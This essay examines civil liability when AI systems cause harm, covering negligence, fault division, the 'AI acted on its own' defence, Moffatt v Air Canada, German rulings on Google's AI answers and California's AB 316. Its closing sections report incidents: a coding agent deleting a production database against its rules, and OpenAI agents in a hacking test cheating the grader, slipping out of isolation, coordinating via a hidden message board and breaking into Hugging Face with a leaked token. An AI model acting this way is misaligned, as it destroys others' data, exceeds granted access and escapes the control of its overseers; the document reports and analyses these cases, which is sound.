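# Blaming the AI: whether a machine's autonomy can shield the people who deploy it

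## Who stands behind an AI system, and how liability works

AI liability is the area of civil law in which courts decide who pays when an artificial intelligence system causes harm. AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and when one causes damage, the organisation that deployed it may argue that the system acted on its own. A recurring dispute is whether this argument should spare the organisation from paying.

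In a hypothetical case, a print shop has bought an AI agent to take customers' orders and tidy the server that holds their image files. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools and accounts that someone has given it. An employee asks the agent to make room on the server for a large new job. It deletes eleven folders, including one that holds the only copies of a photographer's pictures for a book. Nobody told it to delete customers' files. The photographer puts the loss at $100,000. The shop's owner is sorry but says that the agent did it by itself, which is true as far as anyone can tell.

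### The people in the chain

The photographer is the victim. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to work, gives it access and sets its task. The employee is the operator, the individual who works with the system or supervises it while it runs. The employee is also a user, a person whose instructions the system acts on. The photographer would have been a user too if they had typed a request to the agent on the shop's website. The developers are the AI laboratory that trained the language model and the software company that built the agent from it.

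Real chains are often longer. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, separates gathering training data, training the model, designing software around it, fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular task), testing, release and monitoring. A different firm may do each of these jobs, perhaps in a different country, or one firm may do nearly all of them. If the AI laboratory opened a print shop and ran its own agent there, it would be both developer and deployer. If the print shop fine-tuned the model on its old orders, it would take on part of a developer's role.

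When the companies are separate, they can agree on who bears which loss. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who ran an experiment on how mock jurors divide fault for AI harms, give the example of Microsoft, which deployed its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. They treat the split between such companies as mostly a matter of contract. The photographer had no part in negotiating that contract. Such contracts do not bind consumers, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis PYMNTS reports in *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

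Control is also spread along the chain. In one of the Law Commission's examples, a healthcare provider that uses an AI system for diagnosis can stop using it at any time but had little influence over its design. The firm that prepared the training data has no contact with patients but may have considerably influenced the results. Victims also vary in how much control they had. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses to use a self-driving car with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved.

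Herbosch uses "autonomy" in a deliberately unphilosophical sense, to mean that neither the developer nor the deployer has fully fixed in advance what the system will do. A vending machine has no autonomy of this kind, because a programmer has specified the response to every coin and button. A spam filter that learns its sorting rules from examples has a little, and the print shop's agent has more. No programmer wrote a rule about the photographer's folders. What the agent did with them resulted from its training, the goal it was given, and its permission to delete things.

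### Cause, blame and liability

When the owner of an AI system says "the agent did it" to settle who pays for a harm, the owner is only claiming what caused the harm. Deciding who pays takes at least two more steps.

Cause is a question of fact, and the usual test is whether the harm would have happened without a given act or omission. The folders would have survived if the agent had not issued the command, if the employee had not made the request, if the shop had withheld permission to delete, or if the software company had made the agent ask first. By this test, all four caused the loss.

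Blame is a moral judgement on conduct. The Path Model of Blame, a psychological account by Malle and colleagues, links blame for an unintended harm to a person's obligation and capacity to prevent it. Nguyen and colleagues built their experiment on this model. An employee who had no idea that the agent could delete anything deserves little blame for the loss, even though they helped to cause it.

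Liability is a legal duty to pay, and it often but not always follows blame. An employer who picked and trained a driver with great care may still have to pay for that driver's crash. If the shop had found a forgotten backup and restored every folder within the hour, it would have been just as careless, but the photographer would have had no loss to claim for. For some harms, nobody has to pay. The Law Commission points out that this was already true before AI, and that a gap in liability is a problem only if it defeats the law's purposes in imposing liability.

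An owner who uses this excuse argues that the agent caused the harm, so the owner did nothing wrong and therefore owes nothing. Each of those two inferences needs its own argument, because the facts about the agent support only the first claim, that the agent caused the harm.

### What the photographer has to prove

The photographer would look first at the contract with the shop. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published guidance on this in July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by a group of barristers. Whittaker, one of the experts they consulted, summarises its position in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*: contract will generally be the main way of allocating losses within the supply chain, and negligence is the main route to liability where there is no contract.

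Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. It belongs to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which in the United States is mostly state law and mostly made by judges. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises.

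Duty means that the defendant owed this particular victim some care. The shop took in the photographer's files, so it is fairly easy to argue that it owed the photographer a duty. This is much harder to argue against a laboratory that has never heard of the photographer, and the Law Commission regards the duties of firms in an AI supply chain as currently unclear. According to Whittaker's summary, the Taskforce expects the developer of a narrowly targeted application to be a likely defendant, but thinks the developer of a general-purpose model will usually escape liability for uses it could not have foreseen.

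Breach means that the defendant fell short of reasonable care. The photographer therefore has to prove that people were careless, for example that the shop let the agent delete customers' folders with no backup in place. Proving that the agent behaved badly does little to show breach.

The claimant must also show that the breach caused the loss. Under what lawyers call the "but for" test, the claim fails if the loss would have happened without the breach. Suppose the shop's only lapse was not reading the agent's manual, and the manual didn't mention deletion. Reading it would not have prevented the loss, so the claim fails. English courts relax the test in some cases where several parties were each in breach and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. A claimant may then succeed by showing that a party "materially contributed" to the damage.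 Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's note on the Taskforce's statement, reports that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this approach could not extend to AI.

The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable, the requirement that looks hardest to meet when a machine is unpredictable. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, after an enormous number of tests in which it never hurt anyone, and nobody can find out why. The makers could argue that they did not foresee the injury, but in negligence even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism. It may well be enough that a robot sharing a floor with an infant might hurt the infant. The makers' better argument is about breach. If they took every reasonable precaution, they were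 not careless, and they owe nothing in negligence even for a foreseeable injury. Similarly, in the print shop case, lost files are a foreseeable result of giving software the power to delete files, whatever led to this deletion, so the dispute would mainly be about the shop's precautions.

The last requirement is damage of a kind that the law recognises. Courts readily hear claims for injury and damaged property, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue. A claim over deleted pictures could therefore fail, however careless the shop was, if the court sees only a missed payment from a publisher.

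The photographer bears the burden of proving all of this on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely than not. This is a lower standard than in a criminal case, where the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Meeting it can still be hard, because the agent's records are on the shop's server and the developers are the ones who know how it works. The Law Commission worries that victims will lack the expertise to analyse an AI system's outputs, or the money to hire someone who has it.

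Lawmakers can change who bears the burden of proof. A presumption is a fact that a court takes as true until the other side disproves it. For example, a court might presume that a shop was careless if it kept no log of its AI agent's actions. A default goes further by making a named party liable unless that party proves a reason to shift the loss to someone else.

### Paying without having been careless

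Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if they were careful, though the claimant still has to prove the harm and its cause. The familiar American example is the seller of a defective product. One reason courts have given is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than an injured customer can.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by someone else. If an employee carelessly crashes the company car on company business, the employer may have to pay, though employers ordinarily aren't liable for wrongs outside the scope of the job. The print shop could be vicariously liable for its employee if the employee made a careless request to the agent. Whether it can be vicariously liable for the agent depends on the agent's legal status.

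### Dividing one loss

Often more than one party was careless. Suppose the photographer's $100,000 claim succeeds, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the shop for giving the agent too much access, 30% to the software company for leaving out a confirmation step, and 10% to the photographer for keeping no copies.

The effect of the photographer's 10% share of the fault depends on the state. Under comparative fault, the court deducts that share, leaving $90,000. Under the older American rule of contributory negligence, any fault by the victim bars the whole claim, so the photographer gets nothing. Some states deduct the victim's share but bar the claim if the victim bears half the fault or more. English lawyers also use the term "contributory negligence", but they mean a deduction.

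Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share of the $90,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant at fault. A defendant that has paid more than its share then has recourse, the right to recover the excess from the other. If both defendants are solvent, the photographer ends up with $90,000 under either rule. If the shop goes bankrupt, the photographer can collect the full amount from the other defendant only under joint and several liability.

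| Rule between the defendants | Most the shop owes | Most the software company owes | Photographer collects if the shop is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Several liability, with an unpaid share divided among the rest | $60,000, or about $85,700 if the software company cannot pay | $30,000, or $75,000 if the shop cannot pay | $75,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $90,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
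| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

The $75,000 comes from dividing the shop's unpaid $60,000 between the software company and the photographer in proportion to their fault, three to one. If the software company were the one that could not pay, its $30,000 would be split six to one between the shop and the photographer, bringing the shop's total to about $85,700. Nguyen and colleagues found this method much more common in American law than an equal split. In their $100,000 example of joint and several liability, the victim is 1% at fault, a poor defendant 98% and a rich defendant 1%, and the rich defendant can end up paying $99,000.

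Vicarious liability can push a defendant over one of these thresholds, because the employer takes on the employee's entire share of the fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, making the employer jointly and severally liable.

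### Why the photographer cannot sue the agent

The jury in the example could not have given the agent a share of the fault, because the agent is not a legal person. The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, commonly including the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Companies have it, and legal systems have granted a form of it to temples in India and a river in New Zealand. No AI system has it in England and Wales. Frankfurt Kurnit thinks American courts are also unlikely to treat an AI system as an independent legal actor. Legislatures have ruled out legal personality for AI in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and bills are pending in several other states.

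Another, more practical obstacle is that the agent owns nothing and has no insurer. If a court somehow ordered it to pay $90,000, the claimant would have no way to collect the money from it.

The AI agent's legal status also limits what the photographer can claim from the shop. According to Mishcon de Reya's account of the Taskforce's analysis, one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable. On that reasoning, an English shop is vicariously liable for its employee's wrongs but not for harm caused by its AI agent. The law treats duties that cannot be delegated differently, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital that owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm caused by an AI system, even if using the system was not negligent.

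Judges and scholars are still working out how these rules apply to AI. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project its Council approved in October 2024, attempts to draw principles for such cases from existing tort doctrine. Lawmakers who want a default rule have three options. They can place the loss first on the deployer, so that the shop pays the photographer unless it proves a reason to shift the loss. They can place it first on the developer, here the software company or the laboratory. Or they can place it on the system itself, but they would first have to make it possible for a photographer to sue the agent and give the agent money to pay damages.

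## The defence that the AI acted on its own

Whichever party the law makes liable first will look for a reason not to pay. One such reason is the autonomy defence, in which the defendant argues that it should not be liable because the AI caused the harm on its own. The print shop's owner used this defence when the photographer's folders disappeared. The owner's claim that "the agent did it by itself" could mean at least four different things, which challenge different parts of the photographer's case.

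### Four claims in one excuse

The owner may mean that no human chose the act. Denying intent is a good defence to any claim that requires it. If the photographer accused the shop of destroying the pictures on purpose, the shop would win, because nobody there had decided to destroy them. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill that California later enacted, raises but does not answer the question of how fraud or discrimination claims that require intent can work when an AI system causes the harm. Negligence, however, does not require intent. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message still has to pay, even though he did not choose to hit anyone.

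The owner may instead mean that no human could have foreseen what the agent did. This argument fails for the deleted folders, because that kind of harm was foreseeable even if the mechanism was not. The argument is stronger when nobody would have connected the harm with the task. If the agent had left the files alone but had written to the photographer's publisher and cancelled the book, few shop owners would have thought of that risk beforehand. More of them will think of it once such a case has been in the news, so the argument gets weaker with each publicised incident.

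An owner who says that no human could control the agent is disputing breach, because there may have been no reasonable precaution left to take. The owner can also use the claim to dispute causation, if any precaution would have failed. But control includes more than steering the agent while it runs. The owner could have withheld the permission to delete, kept a backup, or not bought the agent. The claim is fairer coming from someone without those options, such as an employee whose boss insisted on using the agent. It can also be a fair reason to hold someone else responsible, since the software company could have added a confirmation step that the shop could not.

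The boldest version of the defence is that the agent is a separate actor that answers for itself. This is a challenge to attribution, which means treating an act or statement as the defendant's own. If a burglar had wiped the server, the shop would blame the burglar, and the only remaining argument would be whether the shop's locks were adequate. The owner wants the agent to count as the burglar, but the photographer can sue a burglar and cannot sue the agent. The defence makes sense when the AI system belongs to someone else. If a customer's own shopping agent had got into the server and deleted the folders, the shop could fairly blame the agent, although in practice it would be blaming the customer.

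Some of these claims undermine each other. An owner who tells the court that nobody can control such agents will struggle to convince it that nobody could have expected one to cause harm.

### The Air Canada chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares offered after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars in total, applied within a week, and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February. An Air Canada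 representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt brought a claim without a lawyer to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. An employee represented the airline. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and gave no reason. In the decision's most famous passage, Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The airline barely made this argument, and the words are Rivers's characterisation of it, not a quotation. As Rivers reports it, the argument would also cover the airline's human staff, which makes it even odder.

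Rivers rejected the argument in a few lines, reasoning that the chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a chatbot or a fixed page.

That answered the claim that the chatbot was a separate actor, but Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This tort requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. On carelessness, Air Canada pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or check one against the other. Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the fare they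 paid and the reduced fare, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

Rivers held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. That finding is narrower than strict liability, which the phrase "responsible for all the information on its website" suggests. The airline had told the tribunal nothing about the nature of the chatbot. If it had shown that its staff tested the chatbot on thousands of questions about fares and corrected the errors they found, it would have had a real argument that it had taken reasonable care, and Rivers would have had to decide how much testing was enough.

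The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada is weak evidence of how a better-prepared deployer would fare. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, was more impressed but still described it as an incremental step from earlier law on businesses and their pre-programmed tools.

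### Google's AI Overviews

Google made a more careful case in Munich. Its AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. In January 2026, somebody searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes", described dubious business practices and subscription traps, and linked the publisher and a related company to firms with which they had no connection. It cited a law firm's article that was not about the publishers. Their lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used and referred them to an online form. Three weeks later, it asked for more information.

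In court, Google argued that it ran a search engine, which automatically displayed information from other people's websites, and that under German law it was therefore liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. It added that sensible users could see from the links where the content came from, could check it, and knew not to trust AI text blindly. Google did not blame its AI, but its argument resembles the separate-actor claim, with other people's websites in the place of the AI.

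The regional court, LG München I (2026), rejected the argument on 28 May 2026. The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement for two main reasons. The AI had composed an answer in its own words and structure, including advice to readers, and, more importantly, it had made claims that were in none of the linked pages. They held that Google had to accept the result as its own because it had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

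The judges agreed that users might be able to check an overview, and might even know they should, but held that a speaker is still liable for a false statement that others could disprove. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The judges also noted that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link behind it.

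They also worried that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of less obvious falsehoods would have nobody to sue. The publishers could not have sued the linked websites, because those websites had never made the false claims.

The court did not have to decide whether Google was at fault, because the publishers asked for an interim injunction, an order to stop, rather than damages. German law grants such an order against whoever caused the interference, regardless of fault, so it did not matter whether Google could have foreseen this particular error. A claim for damages would ordinarily require fault, but Google might still have had difficulty arguing that the error was unforeseeable. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of AI Overviews. The judges refused to ban two of the statements the publishers had listed and ordered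 the publishers to pay a fifth of the court costs.

The judges accepted that no human had chosen the AI's words, but the AI's independence counted against Google in two ways. Google argued that an injunction was unnecessary because its system had changed and no longer produced the text. The judges replied that, given how the algorithms work, nobody could rule out the text appearing again. They also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight against the publishers' reputation because the text was the output of an algorithm and not any person's conviction.

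Google told The Decoder that it planned to appeal and that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, 2026). Another regional court, in Berlin, ruled in Google's favour on 1 June 2026, which may help its appeal somewhat. A perfume maker had complained that AI Overviews named its brands while pointing shoppers to cheaper imitations. The court held that users saw the texts as search results and not as Google's own advertising, so Google was not itself using the trademarks.

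Lawyers disagree about how far apart the two rulings are. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents them as markedly different and leans towards Berlin's view. The firm warns that providers may suppress too much if every generated answer counts as their own statement. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), by SKW Schwarz, another German law firm, argues that the rulings are compatible because the Berlin texts stayed close to their sources and linked each statement to one, while the Munich text contained invented claims. This seems the better account. The Berlin case was also about trademarks, so the court had to consider whether Google was promoting goods, and liability for a false statement was not at issue.

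Later that year, the regional court in Aachen barred false answers in Google's AI Mode, a part of the search engine in which an AI writes longer replies. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the AI had attributed the criminal conviction of a different former professor to a doctor. The doctor wrote to Google on the day they found out, and Google replied that it would take no action. Once an operator has received such a complaint, it can no longer claim that further false answers were unforeseeable.

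The closest ruling on control is a 2025 copyright judgment from Munich, which has been appealed. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, the operators of a language model are liable for infringing outputs because they control them. Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but a simple prompt is not enough. The operators' defence is fair only when somebody else deliberately pushed the system into the act.

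Schneier, a security technologist, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes. If it could avoid liability by replacing them with an AI, it would have a reason to do so even when the AI was worse. The comparison with employees has a legal weakness, because vicarious liability does not cover AI systems, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. But the point about incentives holds whatever legal route a court takes.

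### California's ban

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, so it would cover the laboratory, the software company and the print shop. None of them may argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability. They may also bring evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", which lets the print shop blame the software company but presumably not the software itself.

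The two main sponsors were the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and the Organization for Social Media Safety. In its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), the institute compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. If companies could blame their AI, it argued, developers would have less reason to be careful and victims would have no recourse, because an AI has no insurance or bank account. The institute also expected the bill to reduce motions, appeals and fights over documents, since companies could no longer spend years litigating an undecided point. It had earlier told the Assembly that courts took 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability law as a corner shop.

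Two technology industry groups opposed the bill in the Assembly. Chamber of Progress complained that it "puts the cart before the horse" by restricting what defendants could argue before legislators had settled how to divide liability between model makers, application makers and users. The group also predicted a flood of lawsuits and less investment. TechNet feared that the bill would impose strict liability indirectly. In its view, the bill removed arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and gave courts no guidance for cases with several defendants.

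The version of AB 316 that critics attacked in spring 2025 did not list the defences that would survive. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote jointly to the Senate that they understood the bill's aim, but repeated the worry that a court might read it as excluding all evidence about the AI system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes their letter. Legislators then added the list, and according to the Children's Advocacy Institute, the Senate's amendments ended the opposition. The list resolves most of TechNet's complaint. Chamber of Progress was right that AB 316 does not settle which company should pay, but it is hard to see why defendants should have kept the autonomy defence until that was settled.

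Supporters sometimes promised too much as well. The bill does not ensure that "there is a legal entity held to account", as Maggy Krell, its author, told the Assembly it would. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, wrote more accurately that the bill did nothing to ease the claimant's burden of proof. If the shop and the software company had both been careful, the photographer could still lose to both.

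There is little evidence that defendants had used the defence. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that it did not appear to have been used in California and probably would not work. Senate staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had attempted it, but its only example is Air Canada, which the tribunal treated as a deployer. The Senate's analysis also relies on Air Canada, and quotes a news article that attributes Rivers's phrase about a "separate legal entity" to the airline. The main precedent for the ban is therefore one paraphrased sentence in a small-claims case. The Children's Advocacy Institute cited a related incident. When a researcher complained that a companion chatbot had encouraged suicide, its maker, Glimpse AI, described moderation as censorship of its AI's "language and thoughts". This was a reply to a complaint,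 not a legal defence, but it shows how a company might begin to build one.

Baker Botts contrasts AB 316 with Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on the same day and emphasises intentional misconduct. Where a rule requires intent, a company may be able to defeat a claim entirely by showing that no human chose the act, without having to call the AI autonomous.

The table sets out how AB 316 probably treats each version of the excuse.

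| What the defendant says | Effect of AB 316 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human chose the act | Not a defence in itself, but still relevant if the claimant has to prove intent | AB 316 leaves the claimant's burden of proof unchanged |
| No human could foresee it | Still available | AB 316 expressly keeps evidence about foreseeability |
| No human could control it | Available as evidence of reasonable care, or of another party's fault | AB 316 keeps evidence about causation and comparative fault |
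| The AI is a separate actor | Not a defence | This is the autonomy defence in its plainest form |

### Where foreseeability ends and autonomy begins

The table makes the categories look more separate than they would be at trial. Suppose the photographer sues the shop in California for negligence. The shop's expert tells the jury that the same agent had worked in 3,000 other shops for a year and never deleted a folder without an instruction. AB 316 allows this evidence because it is about foreseeability. The expert then adds that the agent came up with its own plan for making room, and that nobody at the shop or the software company could have predicted it.

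The photographer's lawyer objects that this evidence is the autonomy defence. The shop's lawyer replies that it is still about foreseeability. Both have a point, because nobody could have predicted the plan, and the reason is that the agent came up with it on its own. The judge could admit the evidence but tell the jurors to use it only in deciding what a reasonable shop would have expected, and not to excuse the shop because the agent made the decision. It is doubtful whether jurors can keep those two thoughts separate.

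Causation is a harder question. Courts sometimes hold that an independent and unforeseeable event, called a superseding cause, broke the link between a careless act and the harm. The shop would like to argue that it may have been careless with permissions, but the agent's strange plan destroyed the pictures. AB 316 allows evidence about causation, but this argument is almost word for word the one it forbids.

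The drafting adds to the difficulty because AB 316 mentions causation and foreseeability as affirmative defences, which are reasons why a defendant should escape liability even if the claimant proves their case. In negligence, the claimant normally has to prove causation and foreseeability as part of that case. The legislative papers do not settle the matter. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes an earlier view that defendants might argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Seven weeks later, the Senate committee's analysis said defendants could still rebut every element of the claimant's case. The final text fits the Senate committee's reading better, and a court that followed the Assembly committee's would have to reconcile it with the list of surviving defences.

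The Children's Advocacy Institute's letter argued that the makers and users of AI should be as responsible, or as free of responsibility, as those of any other machine. A judge could therefore test whether AB 316 allows a defence by imagining an ordinary machine in the agent's place. Suppose an old-fashioned clean-up program with a hidden bug had deleted the folders. The shop could still say that 3,000 other shops had used the program safely and that no reasonable owner would have known about the bug, but it could not say that the program had made its own decision. AB 316 should therefore still allow arguments about what the shop knew and did, but not the argument that the AI made its own decision. For the same reason, Baker Botts expects companies to need better records of their testing, monitoring and human oversight.

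The comparison is least useful for arguments that depend on a difference between AI and older machines. Enough testing might have revealed the bug in the clean-up program, but the shop may say that no testing could have revealed what the agent would do, because the agent makes a new plan for every task. This foreseeability argument works only for an autonomous system. But the photographer's lawyer can then ask why the shop gave such a system permission to delete the only copies of a customer's work.

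## Incidents blamed on AI, and who had set the limits

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had an accident very like the print shop's on Friday 24 April 2026. In nine seconds, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live copy its customers relied on, along with the backups. Computing's headline, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, is typical of the coverage. To judge a headline like that, a reader needs to know what the system did, what people had told it to do, what access it had, who had given it that access, and what the organisation said afterwards.

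### The PocketOS deletion

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. During a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and the volume held the production database.

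The agent had written rules, some from Cursor and some from PocketOS. One was never to guess, but it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Another was never to run destructive commands unless the user asked. It is hard to write rules that cover every destructive action. As Crane quotes it, the second rule was about commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, so a very literal reading could exclude deleting a volume at a hosting company.

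The agent got its access from a token, a string of characters that works like a password, which it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete volumes, and that Railway gave every token full power. Railway disputes the claim about full power. In its reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that PocketOS could have used. But he concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the job required. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but there was no such delay when a program sent the request directly, as the agent did.

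The next morning people came to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising guardrails that failed, and Railway even more, rather than leaving the blame with the agent. He also contacted lawyers. He has said less about PocketOS's own part. The company had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and the newest backup it could restore without Railway's help was three months old.

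He gives a lot of weight to the agent's "confession". When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls the agent "on the record, in writing". This is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain a disaster, with the rules in front of it, will write a plausible apology whether or not it describes the real cause. The token and the deletion request are much better evidence.

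### Instruction, permission and capability

The consultant Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the PocketOS agent broke its rules but never exceeded its access. Rules and access are separate limits, and a third limit matters once models become good at getting past controls.

An instruction is what people tell the system to do or avoid. Whoever writes it can make it clearer, and the model's developer can train the model to follow it more reliably, but a deployer that uses only instructions still depends on the model to follow them.

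Permission here means what the system's accounts, tokens and network connections let it do, whatever anyone intended. The deployer usually controls this, as do companies like Railway, which decide how finely customers can divide up access and whether deletions happen immediately. A token that cannot delete volumes protects the database even if the agent ignores its instructions.

Capability is what the model has the skill to do, including obtaining access that nobody gave it. The developer is best placed to measure this and to decide how to test and release the model. A deployer can still choose a weaker model or isolate a strong one more strictly.

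The PocketOS deletion required very little capability, since the agent only had to read a file and send a request. A token with narrower permissions or a delay on Railway's side would have prevented it. Cursor could have required a person to approve the request. Anthropic was less directly involved, though a model that followed its rules more reliably might have stopped to ask. Railway fits poorly into any rule that considers only developers and deployers, because it neither built nor deployed the agent but could have prevented the loss about as easily as anyone.

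### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models obtained access that the company had tried to withhold. The main account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which a model has to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden code. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks before. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

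Most of them had already got the right flag by cheating. They had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

OpenAI had told the agents to solve the exercise, but had not told them to touch Hugging Face. OpenAI published part of the agents' reasoning, in which they refer to this difference several times. One agent wrote that using a leaked token against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and a few words later, "Yet goal solution". When a different agent paused over a similar problem, another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

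In many of the training environments, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or contact between agents. But it had connected the isolated machines to an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. The agents used it to exchange messages and get onto the internet. OpenAI had also reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

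OpenAI had also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed the software service. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. The leaders of that response did not know the board existed. The hacking tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

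If Hugging Face had sued for negligence, OpenAI might have replied that nobody could have foreseen agents escaping onto the internet. That defense would have been reasonable in April but weak by July, because agents had already escaped onto the internet on OpenAI's own network and OpenAI staff had seen them do it. The exact route to Hugging Face was new, but negligence does not require the exact route to be foreseeable.

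In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI described "an unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. In an August post, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Taken alone, that phrase could help a defendant, but OpenAI also listed its own failings in the post. It had missed the significance of the May sightings, and its training had reinforced similar cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try it. OpenAI locked away the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and delayed other training runs.

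### Anthropic's tests and the police tip

Anthropic's first incidents of 2026 also happened during hacking tests. In its prompts, the company wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. According to CyberScoop, a setup error by the company's evaluation partner had left the machines connected to the open internet. Claude then gained access to the systems of real organisations while trying to solve its exercises. Claude caused neither the wrong instruction nor the mistaken internet access.

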